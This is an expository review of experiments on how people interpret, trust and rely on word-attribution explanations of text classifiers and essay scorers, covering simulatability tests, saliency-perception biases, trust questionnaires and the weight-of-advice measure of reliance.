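An attribution score gives an auditor a hypothesis, which can be confirmed by changing the text in a way that matches the claim. Singla and colleagues inserted "The world is flat" at the start of an essay. The words received positive attribution, and the grade rose from 24 to 25 out of 30 with SkipFlow and from 21 to 22 with BERT, while the memory network's grade stayed at 18. This confirms that adding the sentence did not lower that essay's grade under any of the three models. Finding out whether the scorers can recognize a false statement would require comparing it with "The world is round" in the same place.

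Singla and colleagues' finding about obscure vocabulary needs a similar test. Critics had claimed that essay scorers reward difficult words, but "legerdemain" and "propinquity" received negative attribution scores in a computer-generated nonsense essay, and Singla and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim. Those scores compare each word with an all-zero embedding within that nonsense essay. They don't show how a real essay's grade would change if a student replaced an ordinary word with a rare one. Making that replacement in a few hundred real essays, with synonyms as common as the original words as a control, would show this for the scorer tested.

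## Experiments on what people learn from highlighted words

A reader may learn nothing from an attribution even if it is complete, faithful and in the right unit. Computational tests can't detect this because they don't involve readers. Researchers have asked readers what they think an explanation shows and tested whether it helps them predict the model's output.

### Two tests of understanding

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input, which tests whether they know how the model generally behaves. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the input. This tests whether they know what one particular prediction depends on.

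In a forward test, the explanation can reveal the answer. For example, in the two-word review model, "not good" has Shapley values of −1.25 and +0.25. Anyone who sees these values and knows that the empty review gets 3 stars can add the three numbers to get 2 stars, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another.

In a counterfactual test, someone might have to predict the model's rating after "good" is deleted. A reader who takes the word's +0.25 score at face value would predict 1.75 stars, but the model gives 3. She fails the test even though the explanation is correct and she read it correctly. A wrong answer can therefore come from what the scores measure, from the reader misperceiving them, or from both.

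### How readers perceive colored words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied only how people perceive highlighted words. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with the words shaded in stronger or weaker red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to the model. The model supposedly classified sentiment, but the researchers had chosen the shades at random. Long words were therefore no redder than short ones on average, so any higher ratings for long words had to come from the reader or the display.

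The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. They were higher for words in short sentences and for words with strong positive or negative sentiment, and they rose gradually over the session. One participant gave a red period only a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter, so the rating reflected their opinion about periods rather than about the model.

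A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again used random shades. The effect of word length reappeared, but it leveled off only at around 15 characters, perhaps because German words are longer. In the third study, 60 new participants saw integrated-gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Word length biased their ratings too. Word frequency had a significant effect only in this study. Since the researchers tested about ten factors each time, I'd put much less weight on frequency than on length.

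The third study also tested two changes to the display. A bar chart, which gives every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. A color correction based on the ratings from the first study used lighter shades for words that people would probably overrate and darker ones for words they would underrate. The correction removed the drift over the session but replaced the original length bias with a different one. Most other biases remained under both displays. In particular, people still judged a word partly by how its score ranked within the sentence.

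*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with 100 crowdworkers and sentences from Wikipedia. When the shades were random, the first word of a phrase such as "New York" could pull the rating of the second towards its own shade, while an unrelated neighbor pushed the rating away. SHAP scores also produced neighbor effects, but in a different pattern, so a single correction for all heatmaps seems unlikely to work. Giving a phrase one joint score would at least mean that readers don't have to judge "New" and "York" separately.

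### Predicting a classifier from its explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person and collected 2,166 answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new ones. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half of the test items, so knowing the right answer did not help students predict its output.

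On the film reviews, students were right about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range from about −9 to +11. On the tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points, the only clear gain among ten combinations of method and data type. With that many combinations, a result that strong would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight. The study gives no good reason to think that explanations of text help, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

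One of the counterfactual items shows how LIME's weights can mislead a sensible reader. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and LIME gave five of its words weights below 0.04. The edited version changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction switched to negative. A reader who saw such small weights would not expect the switch. But LIME calculates its weights by removing words, so they don't measure the effect of adding "devoid".

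*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used the same before-and-after design with 244 people, each of whom saw either SHAP or one of two other kinds of explanation. Accuracy varied widely between participants both before and after they saw the explanations, which makes a small benefit hard to detect.

### Letting people edit the text

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, suspected that a few examples were not enough for people to learn to predict a model's outputs. People might learn that a particular word matters without knowing how all the words combine. The researchers therefore had 173 crowdworkers edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence that a review was fake, or that it was genuine. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while the BERT classifier was right on 90% of reviews, so participants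 had little useful prior knowledge to rely on.

During practice, participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and had three minutes to edit the review while the model's confidence and the highlights updated. They saw a test review without highlights after every two practice reviews. One group never saw highlights. Two groups saw explanations from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these also got lists of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

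| Explanation during practice | Fall in confidence during practice (points) | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 57.1% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 56.6% |
| Linear imitation | 22.6 | 14.9 | 60.5% |
| Linear imitation and word lists | 29.9 | 23.6 | 55.7% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit, but only while the highlights were on the screen. The clearest lasting gain came from the linear model trained to imitate the original one, shown with word lists.

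The most instructive explanation described a separate model that imitated BERT and agreed with it on only 88% of reviews. It may have taught people more because, unlike integrated gradients, it gives each word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next.

LIME did poorly even though participants used its highlights. The first word they replaced was among the most highlighted fifth 67% of the time, but those edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

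This design would transfer easily to a text regressor, because participants were already trying to change a number. With an essay scorer, the result would be in points. The design still wouldn't show whether participants could predict the size of a change, since the screen displayed the new value after each edit.

### When the favorite explanation misleads

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used classifiers that judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Their 36 participants were computer science students, most of whom had never worked with explanation methods. They predicted a detector's verdicts on one set of documents, studied explanations for another set, and then predicted the first set again. Each person saw only one method: SHAP, LIME or Anchor, which gives rules such as "if the text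 contains this word, the detector will probably say 'machine'". The ratings below are for whether the explanation made clear why the detector had decided as it did:

| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |

Participants rated LIME highest on this question and on two others about usefulness, but it was the only method after which they did worse. That drop was significant (p = 0.006), though the test probably treated each person's several answers as independent, so the p-value may overstate the certainty. Participants improved most after SHAP, but the gain of 2.3 points is well within chance (p = 0.55).

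It is less clear why LIME did harm. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP gave every word a score. A short list is easier to read and may feel more conclusive, even if it is wrong. The LIME explanations also did poorly on some of the computational tests. In one, the researchers mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence whose source matched the verdict. LIME passed 55% of the time, compared with 57% for random scores and 69% for SHAP.

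Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate the explanations, and found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were then better at predicting the model's output on the edited text. On film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Asking users which explanation they find helpful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

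### Do more correct explanations teach people more?

SHAP did better than LIME with users and on most of the computational tests, but the two methods differ in too many ways to tell what caused this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reported an experiment that varied only how correct the explanations were, using jagged curves instead of text. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random ups and downs of similar size, and a heatmap marked the part a simulated AI had supposedly used. Without the heatmap, it was hard to tell the added peak or valley from the others.

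The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw heatmaps of one quality level. In the best condition, the marked region matched the true one exactly. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped the true region. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used.

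| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations improved understanding, but not at every step. People's accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues think points to a threshold. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing and had little room to get worse. The researchers ruled out a further drop of 10 points, but such a drop would have put accuracy at about 44%, below chance.

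Only 23 of the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps got at least 80% right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Participants also overestimated what they had learned. In the 70% group, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

None of this shows how much a better score on a deletion test would help readers of an essay explanation. Baer and colleagues set correctness by hand, as overlap with a known region, and used no trained model. A heatmap shifted by a few points still shows most of a peak, but a highlight shifted by one word can land on "good" instead of "not". Readers also have opinions about which words in an essay should matter, and the curves were designed to exclude such opinions. An earlier image study by Colin and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues review, found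 no clear link between correctness measures and people's predictions. Together with SHAP's negligible benefit in the detector study, this suggests that a good computational score may be necessary for understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

### Size and sign

All the simulation tests so far had two possible answers. A user of an essay scorer has to judge how many points each word adds or takes away and how those points add up. The guess can be too high or too low, by 0.2 points or by 2. Schuff and colleagues used shades of a single color, so their readers never had to tell a positive score from a negative one. The influence of a word's rank within the sentence is also more worrying for regression, because −0.4 points should mean the same in every essay.

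*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared explanations with and without signs. In the study, 20 undergraduates thought aloud while predicting the outputs of classifiers that used tables with five attributes, such as the alcohol and pH of a wine. One version of the explanation showed only how strongly each attribute supported the prediction. Given this version, some students compared the case with examples they remembered, some guessed the direction of each attribute, and some looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine itself. With signed bars, everyone settled on the right approach, which was to add them up.

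They often did so roughly, looking only at the largest bars or counting how many pointed each way. That can be good enough to choose between two classes, but not to predict a grade. If 300 ordinary words add 0.005 points each, they add 1.5 points to the grade, and a reader who looks only at the strongest colors will miss them. The reader also has to know the grade of the reference input.

A few experiments involve numerical outputs, though from tables rather than texts. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), users saw an imaginary alien patient's measurements, how these had changed, a risk score and the attributions, and decided whether the score would go up or down. This tests whether users can predict the direction of a change, but not its size. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), users predicted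 whether the model would make a large error, so the question was again binary rather than numerical. Arora and colleagues mention an experiment on property prices in which people could predict a linear model with two features but failed with eight, far fewer than the hundreds of words in an essay.

None of these experiments asked people to predict the numerical score of a text. Researchers could show people an essay with its grade and its word scores in points, then present an edited version and ask them to predict the new grade. They would record the error in points and whether people correctly predicted a rise or fall. One comparison group would see no explanation, and another would see the word scores without their signs. Some edits should be like deleting "good" from "not good", where adding and subtracting the word scores gives the wrong answer.

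*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models, though cheaper than human participants, can do the task without using the explanation. If a model can grade the edited essay just by reading it, its accuracy is weak evidence of what a teacher would learn from the highlighted words.

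## Experiments and surveys on stated trust

In the study of ChatGPT detectors, participants liked LIME's explanations best but predicted the detector's outputs less accurately after studying them. Similarly, an explanation may make people trust a model more without giving them a good reason to.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

The simplest questionnaire has one item. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted a model's prediction. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, which Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) used in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, has 19 items. They cover the system's reliability, its predictability, familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, how readily the respondent trusts machines in general, and trust in the system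 itself. Researchers reverse the scores for negatively worded items and add up all 19 scores, so totals range from 19 to 95.

Such a total mixes opinions about the system with facts about the respondent. Someone who trusts machines in general will give any system a higher score.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, distinguish trust, a user's willingness to depend on a system, from trustworthiness, which consists of properties of the system such as competence. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's predictions about skin lesions on separate sliders for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so a trust rating may largely be an estimate of how often the model is right.

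A higher trust rating is good only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. Suppose an explanation raises teachers' trust in an essay scorer from 3 to 4 out of 5. The teachers are better informed if the scorer's grades are nearly always within half a point of a careful human grade, but worse informed if a third of the grades are off by a full point. A questionnaire that records only the rise can't distinguish these cases. An explanation that reveals the faults found in the essay-scoring audits should lower trust.

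### Students and automated graders

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, first asked students what they wanted to know, then tested two explanations of an essay scorer. One described in writing how the system grades in general (a global explanation), and the other stated how accurate it is. Compared with no explanation, neither explanation changed students' trust or motivation. The grade had a large influence, especially the gap between the grade students would have given themselves and the one they got.

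*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at the American Educational Research Association meeting in April 2026, found by contrast that disclosing the SHAP mechanism raised subjective trust in an essay scorer based on a large language model. The effect didn't depend on students' computational thinking, their skill at breaking problems into steps a computer could carry out. The increase was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

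In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 155 students in an introductory programming course. The students described in plain English what pieces of code do, and a grader built on GPT-4 judged their answers and wrote feedback. Its output was mainly a verdict of right or wrong, so this wasn't text regression in the usual sense.

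The 81 students in the informed group first read that the grader is about as accurate as human graders, that it judges the overall meaning instead of looking for key words, and that it is occasionally wrong. They then took a quiz on these points, with several attempts allowed. Next to each question they also saw how accurate the grader had been on earlier students' answers. The other 74 knew only that an AI was grading them. Afterwards everyone rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree):

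| Statement | Informed group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve my answers | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I like these graders | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Overall, I am satisfied with them | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I want their feedback when I prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I want them to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

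The difference in perceived accuracy is about 0.36 standard deviations, but it is weak evidence of greater trust. The analysis covered nine statements, and even if the information had affected none of them, at least one p-value this low would occur about 22% of the time, assuming independent answers. The statement about accuracy also repeats what the informed students had just learned for the quiz. Willingness to let the grader mark one's exams is closer to trust as Ventura and colleagues define it. The informed group scored slightly lower on that statement, but chance could easily explain the difference.

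The accuracy figures that students saw may not have been very reliable either. Orgill and colleagues aimed for at least 80% accuracy on at least 20 earlier answers per question. A grader that gets 16 of 20 answers right could have a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%.

The information also did little to reduce the most common complaint, that the grader was too strict. Among students who wrote comments, 26% of those given the information and 30% of the others made this complaint. One student in the control group complained of losing marks over a single missing word.

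### Disappointed students

The results of Conijn and colleagues and of Orgill and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Both studies gave students general information about a grader and its accuracy, and neither changed students' broader attitudes. Only the SHAP study reports a clear rise in trust, and it used a different kind of explanation. If students saw SHAP's word scores for their own essays, they learned something about their own grades that a global explanation can't provide.

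The rise could also have come from the presentation. In an experiment with 245 students at a German university, Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, found that visual elements alone made an essay scorer easier to understand, which made it seem more trustworthy, even with little information about the scoring. Adding AI-specific information to the visual elements risked overloading people. Conijn and colleagues tested global explanations in plain text, so comparing those with a SHAP chart would change both the layout and the content. Showing some students an equally attractive chart with the word scores shuffled would separate the effect of the content from that of the layout.

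A third possibility is that explanations matter mainly to students who are unhappy with their grades. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested three levels of transparency in an online course where students graded one another's work. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the grading algorithm. Too much information eroded that trust again.

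An average over all students can hide such an effect. Suppose 30% of a class is disappointed, and an explanation raises trust by half a point among them but not among the rest. The average then rises by 0.15 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study would need about 700 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. A study of only disappointed students would need 64 in each group. So one essay study might have found no average effect and another a positive effect partly because the share of disappointed students differed.

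This would not make restored trust good in itself. A student who expected a 5 and got a 3 has some reason to suspect a mistake, though she may be overrating her essay. If an explanation reassures her whether or not the grade is right, she loses a useful warning. Students with undeservedly good grades have less reason to be suspicious. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students were less likely to notice a grader's mistake when the mistake was accepting their wrong answer.

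### Formats and added commentary

Chakraborty and colleagues studied Bayesian optimization, a method that looks for good settings by trying some and learning from the results. Their 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommended settings, and had five tries to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. They cooked three eggs without explanations, then three more with explanations in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

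Trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on the 19-to-95 scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may have contributed. Judging by the averages for each group of items, between a third and a half of the increase came from items on familiarity and general propensity to trust, which have little to do with this system.

The explanations also contained better advice than the recommendations. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a starting temperature of 32 degrees when the right value was 34, while the explanation gave a range of 32 to 34. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. People had good reason to trust the system more after it became more useful, but scoring the words in an essay to explain its grade doesn't correct the grade if it is wrong.

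The paper's claim that format doesn't matter is too strong. Trust rose by 3.5 points with rules, 2.6 with bar charts and 1.6 with text. The differences between formats weren't significant, but with 71 people in each group, this doesn't show that the formats are equally good.

Truss and colleagues showed 128 participants seven images explaining models' predictions, once with a written commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. They avoided the problem of order by randomizing which version came first. Average trust was 4.01 out of 5 with the commentary and 3.76 without it, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes. The difference was about the same after excluding the 53 participants who failed at least one attention or honesty check.

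Only one of the seven images explained a prediction from text. It showed a heatmap over a biography from which a classifier had guessed the person's occupation. Trust rose by 0.14 points for this image, which was not significant (p = 0.07), but its ratings were already the highest of the seven and had less room to rise. The result gives little reason to expect that adding commentary to a heatmap of an essay would increase trust much, though it comes from a single example.

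The researchers also instructed the language model to present the image as decision support in its commentary and to mention improvements in accuracy where it had the figures. For an image of a circuit board, the commentary included the claim that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. The version without commentary lacked these favorable claims, so some of the added trust may be a response to them rather than to the explanation.

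Nearly all of the increase in trust went along with an increase in self-rated understanding. Truss and colleagues see this as a sign that commentary raises trust by improving perceived understanding. But they didn't test whether people could predict what the models would do, and people who liked the page better might have rated both their trust and their understanding higher.

### Whether trust follows performance

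A direct test of whether trust is deserved has to compare trust ratings with the model's performance. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 15 skin lesions, each with a classifier's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and an integrated-gradients heatmap. The researchers varied the introduction to the system and the set of 15 cases, and some sets contained more correct predictions than others. Every participant saw the heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether they raised trust.

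The set of cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their general trust, measured by a 30-item questionnaire at the end. A study of an essay scorer that used only a general questionnaire might therefore miss small effects on trust in individual scores.

One introduction warned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. It affected the case-by-case ratings compared with an introduction that gave no examples, though not consistently. On the general questionnaire, the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for people's prior propensity to trust and a few other characteristics. Showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no clear difference.

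To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far each person's trust was from measures of the model's performance, including its accuracy on the cases that person had seen. Which set of cases a person saw explained 30.6% of the variation in this distance on average, compared with 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

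That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 0.70 regardless of the predictions. The distance between trust and accuracy is then 0 for those who saw a set with 70% accuracy and 0.20 for those who saw one with 50% accuracy. The set of cases explains all the variation in distance, even though nobody's rating depended on the accuracy they saw.

Trust ratings and model accuracy are also measured in different units. A rating of 4 on a five-point scale becomes 0.75 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but a person who chooses "agree" doesn't mean that the model is right 75% of the time. For an essay scorer, researchers could instead ask users how many points each grade might be off and compare the answers with the actual errors, measured against a panel of human graders. Trust would be well calibrated if the errors users expected were similar in size to those the scorer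 made on the same essays.

Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants had little chance to improve because they never saw the correct diagnoses. Most students can't check an essay grade against a correct one either, unless a teacher also grades the essay. People who can't check the answer have to rely on the explanation, and Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that persuasive explanations of wrong answers can leave trust almost unchanged.

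## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A questionnaire can show that a teacher trusts an essay scorer, but a student's grade depends on what the teacher does with the score. Suppose she would give an essay 60 points out of 100, the model predicts 80, and she settles on 75. Researchers who study how people take advice measure such a change by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (model − initial)

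Here the weight is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own grade, and 1 means she adopted the model's.

A higher weight isn't always better. If the essay deserves 80, moving from 60 to 75 reduces her error from 20 points to 5. If it deserves 60, the same move creates an error of 15 points. Too much reliance can lower accuracy even when the model is clearly the better grader. Suppose the teacher's own grades are typically off by 10 points and the model's by 5, their errors are unrelated, and neither grades too high or too low on average. If she always gives the model a weight of w, her expected squared error is

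(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

Her typical error is smallest, about 4.5 points, at w = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. At w = 1 it rises to 5 points, because she no longer uses her own judgment.

The best weight also differs from essay to essay. A teacher who adopts every good prediction and ignores every bad one relies on the model appropriately. If there are equally many of each, her average weight is 0.5, but a teacher who does the reverse has the same average. Experiments therefore have to measure reliance separately for good and bad predictions.

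### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's formula, including the amount it adds per bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments.

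Although the formula isn't a post-hoc explanation, it is a demanding test of whether explanations help. Because the model is linear, people who saw its coefficients had a perfectly faithful account, in dollars, of how it made predictions. If that account didn't help them, the reason can't be that it misrepresented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were just as far from the model's predictions as those of people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. They were slightly more confident that the model was right (by 0.25 on a five-point scale).

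People working with a model would have done better on average by following it more closely. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes a table of earlier research that lists average errors of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the predicted price and the floor space only $726,000. The formula made this mistake visible, but people who saw it corrected the prediction less than people who didn't. These are the results for the invented apartments in all four experiments:

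| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before learning about the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

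Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. The other is that in the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the formula guessed its inflated prediction fairly well, and that figure was still on the screen when they estimated the price.

The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the formula still did harm, so the figure left over from guessing can't be the whole explanation. The warning improved people's estimates, though it said only that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the remaining difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.10), though the formula may still have done some harm.

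The third experiment, which measured the weight of advice, found no significant difference between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature model without a formula (p = 0.21). It also didn't matter whether the predictions were said to come from a model or a human expert. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so someone who moved from 60 to 45, away from a prediction of 80, would also have a weight of 0.75. They had to leave out cases where the initial estimate equaled the prediction, because calculating the weight would then mean dividing by zero.

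### Ages in photographs

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested actual attribution scores on a regression task. In the study, 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most saw a neural network's prediction, and some also saw a heatmap of the image. For one group, the heatmap showed integrated-gradients scores from the network that made the predictions. Another group saw scores from a faulty network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and a third saw random blobs near the edges of the picture. All three groups saw equally good predictions.

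| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the network's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the faulty network's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from a model introduced as a teammate called Pat | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |
| Prediction only after making a first guess | 8.5 |

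The network alone had an average error of 8.5 years. Its predictions helped people, but none of the heatmaps made a significant difference. The network's own heatmap did no better than giving the model a name and a picture.

People relied on a prediction nearly as much when its heatmap was random as when it was real. Participants gave the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71. One participant said that the model recognized the face poorly but that the ages sounded mostly right.

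However, the experiment can't rule out moderate effects on reliance, which Chu and colleagues measured as the distance between a person's guess and the prediction. According to their uncertainty ranges, real heatmaps could have brought guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction, and random ones could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away. Either would be a change of 30% to 40%. The measure is also less precise than the weight of advice, because a person whose guess is close to the prediction may have had that guess before seeing it.

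The heatmaps also discarded much of what makes attribution useful for regression, because the researchers took absolute values and rescaled them for each image. A participant could see that the eyes mattered, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted age, or by how many years. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations that show signed contributions in the model's own unit.

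### An accurate model and poor human judges

The main experiments with text used classifiers. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. A linear classifier was right on 87% of the reviews. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, according to the table in Bansal and colleagues, which is close to chance.

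In Lai and Tan's experiments, highlighting the ten words with the largest weights improved people's accuracy only slightly when they didn't see the classifier's prediction. Showing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, to roughly 62%. When people were also told how accurate the classifier was, their accuracy rose to about 75%. Showing the prediction with highlights had a similar effect to stating the classifier's accuracy.

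This sounds like a success for explanations, but people would have reached 87% by accepting every verdict. When a model is that much better than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their decisions. For a question with two possible answers, a user's accuracy is

A = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

where a is the model's accuracy, p is how often the user follows it when it is right, and q is how often she follows it when it is wrong. If an explanation raises p and q by the same amount d, accuracy changes by

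d × (2a − 1)

When a model is right 87% of the time, people who follow it 10 percentage points more often, on correct and incorrect predictions alike, raise their accuracy by 7.4 points. The same increase has no effect on accuracy when the model is right half the time. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people learned when to follow the model.

Lai and Tan found that people followed the classifier's correct verdicts more often than its incorrect ones. But people paid little attention to how high the stated accuracy was. They were more likely to follow the classifier when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure showed poor accuracy.

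### A model about as good as its users

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to prevent people from doing well just by following the model. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average participant, so each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the LSAT questions, where highlighting can't easily show a contradiction.

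The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In every condition, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve the results. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If an AI is right four times out of five, a net effect of zero means the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose four times as much as the rate at which they accepted right ones.

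One beer review began with praise but ended negatively. If the screen highlighted only the words that supported "positive", a participant could stop after the first sentence and miss the ending. In a pilot study, highlighting words for both answers in different colors reduced this overreliance, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw highlights only for the predicted answer.

Bansal and colleagues then tried an adaptive version, which showed reasons for the recommended answer when the AI was confident and for both answers when it wasn't. People seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately with this version, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions compared with the other explanations.

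### Why random highlights helped

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalyzed the hotel-review experiment and the two sentiment tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to people's accuracy, with 95% uncertainty ranges:

| Explanation | Hotel reviews | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | +10 (7 to 13) | | |
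| Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) | | |
| Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) | | |
| Highlights for the predicted answer | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Highlights for both answers | | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive highlights | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Explanations by experts | | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

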